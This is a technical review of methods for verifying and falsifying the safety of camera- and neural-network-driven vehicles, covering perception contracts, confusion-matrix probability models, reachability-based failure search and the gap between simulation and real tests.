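A perception contract is a stated relation between the true state and the estimates that the network may return. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, a preprint of work published in a journal in 2022, derive one from the safety requirement. They do this separately for each cell i of the state space:

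1. Collect images from the cell and run the network on them. Fit a linear formula A_i z + b_i that predicts the network's average estimate from the true value z. This captures any systematic bias.
2. Find the smallest distance from that average to an estimate that would make the controller violate the requirement, taking the worst state in the cell.
3. Permit every estimate within a radius r_i just below that distance.

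For example, suppose a vehicle at offset x from a line moves to x − x̂/2, where x̂ is its estimated offset, and it must never get farther from the line. At x = 1 m, any estimate from 0 to 4 m is acceptable, since 0 leaves the vehicle where it is and 4 m moves it to −1 m. In general, the limits are 0 and 4x. If the network's estimates are 0.4 m too low on average, the average estimate at x is x − 0.4. In a cell from 1 to 2 m, the worst state is x = 1, where the average is 0.6 m from the lower limit, so the contract permits estimates within a radius of 0.6 m of the average. In a smaller cell from 1.5 to 2 m, the radius grows to 1.1 m. In any cell that contains x = 0, the radius is zero, because only a perfect estimate keeps a vehicle exactly on the line.

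Hsieh and colleagues first applied the method to a simulated electric car that keeps its lane on a straight road. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in 512 × 256 images, and further software turns them into the car's distance d from the lane centre and its heading difference ψ. The car starts within 1.2 m of the centre and 15° of the road's direction, and must stay within 2 m. The requirement they used for each step is that the combined error

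|ψ + arctan(K d / v)|

does not increase, where v is the speed and K a constant of the controller. They divided the starting region into 40, 80 or 160 cells and used at least 300 images per cell, from roads with two, four and six lanes by day and at dawn. CBMC, a program that checks C code, then confirmed that the controller and vehicle model meet the requirement with the contract in place of the camera and network.

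To test how often the real perception software satisfies the contract, they sampled new images and measured the share of estimates that fell within it, which they call precision. With 160 cells, precision exceeded 90 percent in several cells. It was higher with smaller cells and when the test images showed only two-lane roads. But precision was low in a band of cells where the car is off to one side and already pointing back towards the centre. There the two terms of the combined error cancel, so the error is near zero and almost any misreading increases it, as in the cell around x = 0 above.

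The second system was a robot that drives between rows of crops, where it must stay within 0.228 m of the middle and within 30° of the row's direction. The images came from five simulated fields, with corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. Hsieh and colleagues show the precision for this robot as colour maps, without percentages. The pattern was the same, with precision low near the middle of the row and higher for smaller cells.

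The proof shows that the car is safe if its perception stays within the contract, but how often that happens is only estimated from samples. At a precision of 90 percent, the chance that 20 perception estimates in a row all stay inside the contract would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, if the estimates were independent. The proof does not cover a run that leaves the contract, but such a run may still be safe. The contract requires the error not to increase at any step, and a car near the lane centre can break that rule repeatedly without coming close to the 2 m limit. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the precision as a probability of safety, because they sampled states and surroundings uniformly, and a real car would not encounter them that way.

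### Probabilities from a confusion matrix

A second approach records every estimate the network has been seen to make and how often it makes each one. It uses a confusion matrix, a table developers already use to count how many test images of each kind a network classifies correctly or mistakes for another kind.

In a two-state example, a vehicle is either in the middle of a taxiway or at an edge, and a network has classified 1,000 images from each position:

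| True position | Estimated "middle" | Estimated "edge" |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 950 | 50 |
| Edge | 100 | 900 |

When the estimate is "middle", the controller holds its course. A vehicle in the middle stays there, but a vehicle at the edge leaves the taxiway. When the estimate is "edge", the controller steers across the taxiway, which returns a vehicle at the edge to the middle but moves a vehicle in the middle to an edge.

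A vehicle that starts in the middle is at an edge after one step with probability 0.05, so it leaves the taxiway in the second step with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. It is at an edge after two steps with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so it leaves in the third step with probability 0.00475. The probability that it has left the taxiway is therefore 0.975 percent after three steps, and it rises to about 38 percent after 100. This model is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one and on chance. A probabilistic model checker does the same calculation for chains with many more states.

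In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues built such a chain for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and estimates position and heading from 360 × 200 colour images. They divided position into five strips 3.2 m wide and heading into three ranges of about 23° each. The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35° from the centreline's direction.

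They filled the matrices from 11,108 images. For heading, the shares were:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network put 62 percent of images in the correct strip and 70 percent in the correct heading range. To improve accuracy, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a run-time guard, which can reject images during operation. They used a separate set of images to find patterns of values inside the network that accompany errors of more than 1 m or 5°. When such a pattern appears, the system takes another picture, and after ten consecutive rejections it hands over to a fail-safe such as the pilot. The guard rejected 18 percent of the images, and accuracy on the rest was 66 percent for position and 76 percent for heading.

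Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the resulting failure probabilities and print the model behind them. Multiplying out its probabilities for an aircraft that starts on the centreline, points straight ahead and makes three moves gives:

| Failure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turns too far | 1.71% | 0.76% |

A modest gain in accuracy thus more than halves both risks, because a failure requires several errors in a row. The chain also shows that the network needs work on the right-hand side of the taxiway, where it recognises the aircraft's heading only about half the time. Without the guard, 99 percent of the probability of leaving the taxiway comes from that side.

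The model checker PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to evaluate a longer horizon of 30, but Păsăreanu and colleagues look only at short runs because a separate planner sets a new waypoint for each stretch of taxiway. They describe the result as an average-case analysis, so even a very low failure probability does not count as "proved safe". A positive failure probability in the chain does not count as "shown unsafe" either, because no one has replayed a concrete run.

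### How certain are the probabilities?

The entries of a confusion matrix are estimates. In the two-state example, 100 misreadings in 1,000 images give a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.2 to 12.0 percent for the true rate at the edge, and the 50 misreadings in the middle give 3.7 to 6.5 percent. The chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps is about 0.6 percent if both rates are at their lowest and 1.5 percent if both are at their highest. This range has at least 90 percent confidence, because each of the two intervals may miss the true rate 5 percent of the time.

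Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to do this kind of calculation for the aircraft, with confidence levels from 95 to 99 percent. Their charts of the intervals extend to 4 percent for leaving the taxiway and 6 percent for turning too far. The guard both lowered and narrowed the intervals. FACT could not handle more than three moves within two hours.

To get that far, they also left out every error that never occurred in the data, such as reading a left heading as a right one. None of the 2,101 images produced that error, but its true rate could be as high as 0.14 percent (three divided by 2,101) at 95 percent confidence. On the one model small enough to analyse with and without the unseen errors, including them barely changed the result.

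The intervals account only for the limited number of images, not for the error introduced by simplifying the aircraft's motion. A sound cell abstraction would include every cell the aircraft could reach next, but this model has exactly one for each combination of cell and steering command. For example, it treats an aircraft 1.5 m to the right of the centreline and pointing 10° further right as centred and straight. If the aircraft holds its course, it stays in that cell forever in the model, while a real aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s would enter the next strip within a second.

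### The weakest assumption on the network

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute which sequences of estimates are safe, without considering how likely they are, from the controller and the vehicle dynamics alone. They call the resulting condition the weakest assumption because the system is safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy it.

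The algorithm first checks that the system is safe with perfect perception, since otherwise no network could make it safe. It then marks the failure state and works backwards, marking each situation in which the vehicle's next movement leads to failure whatever the network does. Finally, it removes the marked situations, leaving a finite graph whose paths are the safe sequences.

The two-state vehicle's estimate must be "edge" whenever the vehicle is at an edge. Either estimate is acceptable in the middle, because a wrong "edge" there takes the vehicle to an edge, where a correct estimate brings it back.

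This rule refers to the true position, which the vehicle does not know, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also derive an assumption for use during operation that refers only to the estimates. If the vehicle starts in the middle, its position can be worked out from the estimates, and the rule becomes that "edge" must come in pairs. A monitor can then reject "middle" after an unpaired "edge" before the controller acts on it. If the vehicle might start in either position, a first estimate of "middle" could send it off the taxiway, so the monitor must reject it. An estimate of "edge" makes the vehicle steer across, which swaps the two possible positions and leaves the same uncertainty, so the only safe sequence is "edge" every time. The rule is this strict because the algorithm treats a sequence as unsafe if it is unsafe from any possible starting position.

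Păsăreanu and colleagues say that proving in advance that a real camera and network satisfy the assumption is infeasible for the same reasons that make the original problem hard. They propose using the assumption as a specification for training and testing, and as a monitor. The monitor gives a worst-case guarantee within the model of the vehicle, provided the vehicle has a safe action to take when the monitor rejects an estimate. A strict monitor may interrupt the vehicle often, so they also use measured error rates to estimate how often.

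### Errors that persist, and light that changes

The Markov chain draws the error at each step independently of earlier errors. Real errors often have lasting causes, such as glare or a worn marking, so one misreading makes the next more likely. In the taxiing model without the guard, the main route off the taxiway consists of three wrong commands, with probabilities of 26.6, 19.9 and 17.2 percent. Multiplying these, as the chain does, gives 0.9 percent. If a low sun caused all three, the aircraft could leave the taxiway by this route in up to 17.2 percent of runs, with the same confusion matrices. The true figure could also be zero, if the conditions that cause one of the errors never cause the others.

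The guard depends on the same premise. If rejections are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about three in 100 million. But ten pictures taken in quick succession show nearly the same scene, so if the guard rejects the first, it may well reject them all. Contracts and weakest assumptions avoid this problem because they cover every sequence of permitted estimates, however the errors are related.

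Păsăreanu and colleagues also state the premises that the test images are representative of those the aircraft will see and that the distribution of images does not change over time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows how much depends on these premises by giving separate TaxiNet matrices for bright and dark conditions. In bright conditions, the network read 964 images of a centred, straight aircraft correctly and 44 as centred but turned to one side. In the dark, the counts were 499 and 621. For a straight aircraft in a neighbouring strip, the network read 475 images correctly in bright conditions. In the dark, it read 125 correctly and mistook 765 for images of a centred aircraft that had turned.

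A single matrix that pools both conditions would be accurate for neither, and the failure probability computed from it would depend on the mix of images in the test set. Adding more images in the same proportions would narrow the confidence intervals but would not correct this error.

### Checking the model in a new environment

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the last of these problems by testing whether the probabilities still hold where the vehicle will operate. The method has three steps.

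The abstraction replaces each transition probability with a confidence interval, as in the two-state calculation above. It also allows a cell to have several successors, which the simplified taxiing model did not. The result is an interval Markov decision process, which represents every chain whose probabilities lie within the intervals.

To verify the system, a model checker finds the least favourable probabilities and successor states, then returns a lower bound 1 − β on the probability that a run meets the requirement. This bound holds with confidence 1 − α over the data.

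To validate the old intervals in the new environment, Peper and colleagues collect new data there and compute how likely it is that the true error rates fall within them. Suppose the two-state network misreads 105 of 1,000 new edge images. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the true rate lies within the old interval of 8.2 to 12.0 percent is about 92 percent. With 150 misreadings, it is below 1 percent. They compute this probability for each cell and report the median as the confidence 1 − γ that the old guarantee still applies.

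A smaller α gives wider intervals, which lower the guaranteed success rate but make a new environment more likely to fit within them. Someone who deploys the system can therefore accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for covering more conditions.

They first tested this on a simulated agent that has no camera and must reach a point in a 12 × 12 square using a noisy estimate of that point. With 576 cells, 200 estimates per cell and α = 0.05, the guaranteed success rate ranged from 69 percent for the farthest start to 84 percent for the nearest. These bounds are cautious. In the comparison with new environments, the model checker's guaranteed success rate was 58 percent, but all 1,000 simulated runs succeeded in each of four unchanged environments.

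The validation step gave those four environments a confidence of 65 to 78 percent. It gave 0 percent to ten environments with a large constant error added to the estimates, where the success rate was between 2.5 and 50.5 percent. The confidence values separate the two groups perfectly, but Peper and colleagues left out smaller errors, such as one that would cut the success rate from 100 to 70 percent, because they could not say whether those environments fell outside the model.

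The second test used a camera in the hill-climbing mountain car task, with a network that estimates the car's position from noisy images. The guaranteed probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps was 99.91 percent from two reported starting states. In both, the car is on the final slope and already moving fast towards the goal. In the standard version of this task, the engine and gravity together change the speed by at most 0.0035 per step. A car that starts at position 0.2 with speed 0.07 therefore passes the goal at 0.45 within five steps, even if it throttles backwards throughout, and the other starting state is even closer to the goal. The bound is not evidence about the network, because it would hold even without a camera.

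Some details of the method also weaken the guarantee:

- The printed algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a cell, but not among the cells. With α = 0.05, the intervals of any one cell hold with 95 percent confidence, but the confidence that those of all 1,008 mountain car cells hold at once can be far lower.
- It finds the successors of a cell by testing only its corners. The controller is a neural network, which may choose a different action in the interior. Peper and colleagues checked that the model covered all their sampled runs, but that doesn't rule out a missing arrow.
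- The theorem about new environments applies to the most conservative version of the validation step, whereas the experiments report the median over cells. If the network failed in 40 percent of the cells, the median could remain high.

The first two problems are easy to fix by using a smaller α per cell and bounding the controller's actions over the whole cell. Both changes would lower the guaranteed success rates. The independence assumption also remains, because the model draws new surroundings at every step.

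The amount of data is harder to reduce. Peper and colleagues collected 100 observations in each mountain car cell, or about 100,000 for two state variables with roughly 30 divisions each. At that rate, a drone with six state variables would need around 70 billion images. Peper and colleagues suggest using models that share information between neighbouring cells. This would take fewer images, but it relies on assuming how smoothly the network's errors vary from one state to the next.

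## How is a camera-driven system shown to be unsafe?

Showing that a vehicle is unsafe requires a concrete run in which it fails, and neither a perception contract nor a failure probability provides one. Other people must be able to repeat the run. Anyone who has the model can do so from the starting state and the surroundings e at every step, by computing the images, actions and states up to the violation.

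Most failing runs reach an unsafe state, but a run can also fail by never reaching its target. If there is a time limit, the run fails if the vehicle is still outside the target when time runs out. Without a limit, a finite run proves the failure only if it returns exactly to an earlier state and then repeats itself. For example, the faulty one-pixel vehicle moves from 0.9 to 1.9 and back forever, so it would never reach a target at [0, 0.5).

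One failing run proves the model unsafe, because the safety requirement must hold for every run. Searching for such a run requires no bounds on the network's output, only running the network on one image at a time. As Mitra and colleagues note, simulation and field tests therefore work even on full-scale systems. But a search that finds no failing run doesn't prove the model safe, because it may have missed the starting states that lead to failure.

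Repeating a run can also be difficult. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a car running the Apollo driving software, both in a simulator and on a track. When they ran one simulation five times with identical settings, the car took a slightly different path each time. The simulator is deterministic, so they attribute the variation to Apollo or to its connection with the simulator. Such timing differences belong to e, and the record of a failing run has to include them.

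### Sampling starts

The simplest search picks starting conditions, simulates a run from each and checks for violations. In Fremont and colleagues' scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and walks on. The pedestrian's delay before setting off varies from 7 to 15 seconds, the distance walked before hesitating from 4 to 7 m, and the length of the hesitation from 1 to 3 seconds. The centres of the car and the pedestrian must stay more than 2.5 m apart.

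For each run, the search tool VerifAI records a margin, which is the smallest distance minus 2.5 m. A negative margin means the run violated the requirement, and a small positive margin means it nearly did. Some search methods use this margin to choose the next start, but here the tool sampled at random. About 2 percent of the 1,294 simulated runs violated the requirement. Random sampling works well at that rate but becomes slow when failures are much rarer.

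### Carrying whole regions forward

AirVerif's search algorithm, FindCollisions, follows image-invariant regions instead of single positions, so one step of the search covers infinitely many runs. Unlike AirVerif's proof algorithms, FindCollisions continues after the first collision, because Habeeb and colleagues want many different failures that engineers can use to retrain the network.

The algorithm first follows the regions where the network steers most directly towards obstacles. It picks a position in each region, finds the distances d₁, …, dₙ to nearby obstacles, and computes

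P = 1/d₁ + … + 1/dₙ

The direction in which P rises fastest points towards the obstacles. Nearer obstacles affect it more, with one 1 m away weighted four times as heavily as one 2 m away. The region's priority is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the one the network commands. If the only obstacle is a tree 30° to the left, the region's priority is 1 when the network commands a 30° left turn, 0.87 when it commands going straight, and 0.5 when it commands a 30° right turn.

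All positions in a region move by the same amount, so subtracting the movements from a colliding position gives the exact start of a failing run. The solver sometimes runs out of time before it has listed every region. It may then miss some failures, but the collisions it has already found remain valid.

Habeeb and colleagues compared FindCollisions with a simulation that used the same priorities but followed single points. The simulation divided the starting cube into small parts, picked a random point in each and simulated the points in order of priority. Each method had 30 minutes per scene.

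| Edges in scene | Collisions, simulation | Collisions, FindCollisions | First collision, FindCollisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0 | 1 | 291 s |
| 42 | 0 | 4 | 27 s |
| 51 | 0 | 6 | 141 s |
| 57 | 0 | 12 | 88 s |
| 78 | 0 | 7 | 55 s |
| 171 | 0 | 3 | 273 s |
| 786 | 0 | 3 | 709 s |
| 45 | 15 | 3 | 97 s |
| 186 | 23 | 8 | 357 s |

In the first seven scenes, few starting positions lead to a collision. A simulation started from random points can easily miss a sliver of failing positions, while FindCollisions covers the whole sliver as soon as it follows the region containing those positions. In the last two scenes, collisions are common, and the simulation found its first within a second. The simulation needs only one image per step, whereas FindCollisions has to work out all the images visible from a region before it moves on.

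The totals count slightly different things. Two simulated collisions can start from almost the same point in the same region, so 23 simulated collisions may represent fewer distinct failures than 8 regions do. As printed, FindCollisions also continues to track a region after a collision, so some of the collisions it finds may involve a drone that had already crashed.

When only one failing run was needed, AirVerif's basic proof algorithm found a collision sooner than FindCollisions in six of the first seven scenes. In the other scene, which had 78 edges, it had to explore 16 paths and took 334 seconds, compared with 55 for FindCollisions.

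### Mapping all the failing starts

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, search simultaneously for all starting states that lead to failure. They use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that works backwards from the unsafe states to compute the backward reachable tube. This tube is the set of all states from which the vehicle enters an unsafe state within a given time.

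The method gives each state s a margin l(s), which is positive when the state is safe and zero or negative when it isn't. For the taxiing aircraft, l can be 10 − |p|, the distance in metres to the limit. The value V(s) is the smallest margin on the whole run that starts at s, so the run fails exactly when V(s) is zero or less. In discrete steps, with k steps left,

V₀(s) = l(s)

V_k(s) = min{ l(s), V_{k−1}(s′) }

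where s′ is the next state. Suppose an aircraft is 8 m off the centreline, which is a margin of 2 m, and its next state already has the value −0.5 because the run from there ends up 10.5 m off. The smaller of 2 and −0.5 is −0.5, so the run from 8 m fails too.

This saves a great deal of rendering. The computer needs one image for each state on a grid, to find out which way the controller steers there, and the values of neighbouring states already summarise the rest of the run. A separate simulation from every grid point would need a new image at every step. Chakraborty and Bansal solve the continuous-time version of the rule,

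min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f, l − V } = 0

where f is the rate at which the state changes under the controller. The first term is the rate at which V changes along the run. It is zero while the worst moment is still to come, and when the worst moment is now, V equals l.

The computed tube is only an estimate, because the images come from a photorealistic simulator and the method has no images for states between grid points. Showing that a state inside the tube is unsafe requires replaying a run from it, and states outside the tube are not proved safe.

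### The failures they found

The first test system was the taxiing aircraft in X-Plane, with its distance along the runway as a third state variable. The grid had 101 points per variable, spaced 22 cm apart across the runway, 1.5 m along it and 0.56° in heading, which required about a million images. Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the tube for perfect estimates of position and heading, so if a starting state fails only with the camera, the vision system must be the cause.

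Many of these starts were near the edge of the runway with the nose pointing outward, so the camera captured little of the runway. The tube was also larger on the right of the centreline, because the camera is on the right wing and captures less of the runway from that side.

In one failure, the network misidentified a marking at the side of the runway as the centreline in the morning and steered the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft taxied correctly when Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to cause this error. They then blended the morning version of the marking into the night image, and the position error grew as the marking became brighter. Darkness had the opposite effect elsewhere on the runway, where the centreline was hard to see at night and the aircraft left the runway from a starting state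 that was safe in the morning.

The second system was a wheeled robot that uses a camera to reach a goal inside an office building. Its five state variables were two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate, and the grid had about 24 million points. The robot clipped table corners and chair legs, and tried to drive through gaps narrower than its body. It also drove into a glass door through which the floor was visible, and into a wall the network treated as open space. When Chakraborty and Bansal changed the colour of the wall, the network steered the robot along the floor instead.

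Computing the aircraft's map took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days. For the robot, the figures were 6.5 days and about 11,000 days. The map is faster only when the goal is to find every failure. Random simulation took an average of 145 runs to find the failure caused by the runway marking, or about 15 minutes at six seconds per run.

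Each map also covers only one set of surroundings, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, therefore train a neural network to approximate V. The network also takes the time of day and cloud cover as inputs, so one network covers morning, evening and night under clear and overcast skies. They use the failures they find to retrain the controller and to train a detector that triggers a fallback controller. They warn that retraining can introduce new failures, so the search has to be repeated afterwards.

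### Rounding errors

Computers round most numbers, so a run that barely enters the unsafe set may do so only because of rounding. Suppose a vehicle starts at 0.1, moves by 0.2, and is unsafe beyond 0.3. It stops exactly at the limit and is safe, but in standard 64-bit arithmetic its computed position is 0.30000000000000004, which counts as a violation. Rounding can also hide a real violation.

With a neural network in the loop, a tiny rounding error can have a large effect. If the scores for "left" and "right" are almost equal, the error can reverse the command, and the runs with and without it then move further apart at every step. Even the order in which a processor adds numbers can cause this. AirVerif avoids part of the problem by describing its regions with exact fractions, although numbers such as cos 30° can't be written as fractions and must be rounded first.

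Akinwande and colleagues recompute each failing run at higher precision, which removes most false alarms of this kind. Higher precision cannot settle an exact tie like the one at 0.3. That requires exact arithmetic, but it is usually easier to look for another run that fails by a wide margin.

Replaying a failed run at higher precision can also miss a real failure. The vehicle's own computer rounds its calculations, and that rounding can send the vehicle off the runway even when the more precise replay stays safe. A run intended as evidence about the deployed software should therefore also fail in the arithmetic that software uses.

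### From the simulator to the track

A failing run proves that the model is unsafe, but the real system may still be safe. To justify using synthetic scenes, Habeeb and colleagues cite Fremont and colleagues, who report that 62.5 percent of test cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on a track, and 93.3 percent of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

These percentages come from only 23 track runs. Fremont and colleagues chose two test cases from their pedestrian scenario that were unsafe in simulation and ran each four times. Five of the eight runs violated the distance requirement, and in one of them the car hit the pedestrian dummy. They also chose five cases that were safe in simulation, three of them only marginally, and 14 of the 15 runs stayed safe. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be 24 to 91 percent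 for the violation rate in the unsafe cases and 68 to almost 100 percent for the share of safe runs in the safe cases. Repeated runs of the same test case are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The figures also provide little evidence about cameras, because Apollo's obstacle detection used LiDAR, even though the car carried three cameras. Fremont and colleagues attribute one of the six unsafe runs, the collision, to a failure to detect the pedestrian. They attribute four to planning, in which the car alternated between yielding and overtaking, and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk.

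Individual runs varied widely. In one case, the smallest distance was 4.78 m in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m on the track. Some of the variation came from the equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. But when Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four track runs with the measured timings, the paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point. They conclude that their simulator is not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

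### Newer comparisons

Later experiments with small model cars do use cameras, and they show that simulation can both underestimate and overestimate failures. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, tested three lane-keeping networks on a 1:16 scale car and on a detailed simulation of it. Corrupted images caused more frequent and more severe failures on the real car, while images altered to mislead the network caused more failures in simulation.

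*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a camera-driven controller with a LiDAR-based one on a small car that had to avoid obstacles. The study also used mixed reality, in which the real car drives while a computer inserts virtual objects into its sensor data. The table shows the share of runs that failed.

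| Test | Simulation | Real car | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| LiDAR, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The simulation gave the wrong outcome for every camera run in the table. The network had trained only on real images, which may explain why it failed on simulated ones in the first test. In the second, the simulated room probably lacked the visual details that caused the network to fail in the real one. When the researchers gave the LiDAR system the obstacles' true positions, all eight real runs succeeded, so its failures came from perception. Two easier tests produced no failures in simulation or reality. The samples are as small as those of Fremont and colleagues, but five false alarms out of five are enough to show that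 a camera failure in simulation need not recur on the vehicle.

Mixed-reality testing matched the real-world failure counts, but it needs the real vehicle and location, so it cannot replace a search through thousands of simulated runs. It is better suited to checking the failures that such a search finds.

Engineers from several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), say that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception, because lighting, shadows and reflections are costly to reproduce. Research rarely measures the whole chain from sensor to outcome. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviewed 235 studies and found that only 61 report more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor realism, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those 61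 may not establish which differences between simulator and reality change the verdict of a test.

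## Which simplifications does a proof rest on?

The track tests and model cars gave different results from their simulations, in both directions. Whether a verdict about a model holds for the real vehicle depends on which runs the model contains, as a verdict about a graph depends on which paths the graph contains. A verifier can prove that a graph covers every run of a model because the model consists of equations, but there is no such proof that the model covers every run of the real vehicle.

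### When a verdict carries over

| The model compared with reality | "Proved safe" | "Shown unsafe" | Simplifications with this effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains every real run, perhaps with others | Carries over | May be a false alarm | Light that may change at every step |
| Omits some real runs and adds none | May miss a real failure | Carries over | Static scene, fixed light, point-sized vehicle |
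| Omits some real runs and adds others | Needs further evidence | Needs further evidence | Black-and-white pixels, pinhole optics, fixed camera direction, simplified dynamics |

A run here means a sequence of states, not of images. If the model contains every real run, then any real failure also appears in the model, so proving that the model has no failures rules out real ones. Any failure found in the model is real when the model contains only real runs.

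For each simplification, the entry in the last column assumes that the rest of the model is exact. A method that combines several simplifications nearly always omits some runs and adds others.

### The simplifications one by one

AirVerif and CamVerif keep the scene and its lighting constant. A real scene can also stay still under the same lighting, so a collision in the model could happen in reality if the rest of the model were exact. But a proof doesn't cover changes to the scene, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the road.

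Both tools also treat the drone as a point. A point can fly through a 20 cm gap that would stop a drone 40 cm across, so a proof may miss a collision, although any collision for the point is also a collision for the drone. Habeeb and colleagues write that their method extends easily to a vehicle with a given polyhedral shape. Widening every obstacle by the distance from the drone's centre to its farthest tip would also work, though it could count some safe paths as collisions.

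A pinhole camera model without blur or noise produces cleaner images than a real camera, and the controller may respond differently to the two. Interval images, which give each pixel a range of values, can be adjusted to account for both effects. If noise changes a colour value by at most 3 levels out of 255, extending each pixel's range by 3 at both ends covers it. If blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours in fixed proportions, mixing their ranges in the same proportions covers it. Wider ranges make it harder to rule out commands, but CamVerif's proof for the first London scene would still hold however wide the ranges were, because it already allows all three commands in every cell.

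*NNLander-VeriF* also models camera images as black-and-white pixels, although real images contain shades of grey. This simplification matters less if the aircraft converts each photograph to black and white before the controller receives it.

Assuming that the camera's direction is fixed can have a large effect. Turning AirVerif's camera by 0.84° shifts the picture by one pixel. Moving it 29 cm sideways shifts an object 20 m ahead by the same amount. If the drone turned its nose by 30° when commanded to turn, an object straight ahead would leave the picture. A quadcopter can fly sideways without turning its nose, but it has to tilt, which also changes the picture.

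The proofs also rest on simplified dynamics. In AirVerif's model, the drone reaches each new velocity instantly, while a real one needs time to accelerate. The braking car's model has a smaller error. It moves the car at its old speed throughout each 0.05-second step, although a real car slows down during the step. Over a full stop from 30 m/s, this adds about 0.75 m to the stopping distance, more than the length of a cell. The model leaves out the real run, even though the error looks cautious. The real car takes each picture from a slightly different distance, and the network could respond differently there. Letting the distance vary by an extra 1 cm at each step would include the real run.

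Low resolution and small networks simplify the vehicle rather than the model of it. A proof for 8 × 16 pixel images applies to an aircraft that shrinks its images to that size. The colour braking proofs by Akinwande and colleagues also apply to a car that uses their convolutional perception network. They don't cover a car with the larger attention network because that network may do worse on some images, even though it estimates distance more accurately on average.

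Methods that learn from data also depend on that data being representative, as Mitra and colleagues stress. Suppose a system fails in at most 5 percent of runs under the recorded conditions, but 10 percent of its future runs take place in fog, which the data doesn't include. If it failed in every foggy run, its total failure rate could reach 0.9 × 5 + 10 = 14.5 percent.

### The methods compared

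| Method | What replaces the camera | What may vary | What must hold for a guarantee to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric camera network | Pinhole drawing of two runway lines | Aircraft state only | The controller treats real images like the drawings |
| Image-invariant regions and interval images | Pinhole rendering of a fixed scene | Camera position | Scene, optics and motion match reality |
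| Bounds on splat images | Scene fitted to photographs | Camera position and angle, some objects | The fitted scene matches reality; there is no closed loop yet |
| GAN | Generator trained on simulated images | Unnamed latents, at every step | Some latent value reproduces every real response |
| Deterministic world model | One generated image per state | Vehicle state only | Light and weather don't change the action |
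| Stochastic world model | Generator trained in one simulated town | Sun's altitude, at every step | Some altitude reproduces every real response |
| Perception contract | A set of permitted estimates | Any permitted estimate, at every step | Real estimates stay within the contract |
| Confusion matrix | Measured error frequencies | Random errors | Frequencies stay the same and errors are independent |

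A perception contract needs evidence only about estimates, which is easier to collect than the evidence about images or control actions that the camera methods need. But a neural network verifier can't supply the evidence for a contract because, as Mitra and colleagues point out, it relates the network's output to the true state, which isn't one of the network's inputs.

### Light that changes at every step

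In the stochastic world model for colour braking, the sun's altitude may change at every step, although it stayed fixed during each training drive. The real sun's altitude changes by at most about 0.05° during the longest stop, which takes 11.9 seconds.

In a small example, a vehicle starts on a line and each step moves it from offset x to x − 1.5x̂, where x̂ is its estimated offset. A low sun makes the estimate 1 m too high, and a high sun makes it 1 m too low. The vehicle is unsafe if it is 2 m or more from the line.

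| Sun | Offset at each step, in metres |
|---|---|
| Always low | 0, −1.5, −0.75, −1.13, … |
| Always high | 0, 1.5, 0.75, 1.13, … |
| Low, then high | 0, −1.5, 2.25 |

Under a steady sun, the vehicle never gets more than 1.5 m from the line. If the sun changes after the first step, the vehicle overcorrects, the new error pushes it further in the same direction, and it becomes unsafe.

The extra freedom can't make a proof wrong, but it can prevent one, as it does here. Refinement wouldn't help, because the failing run is a genuine run of the model, even though it can't occur under a real sun.

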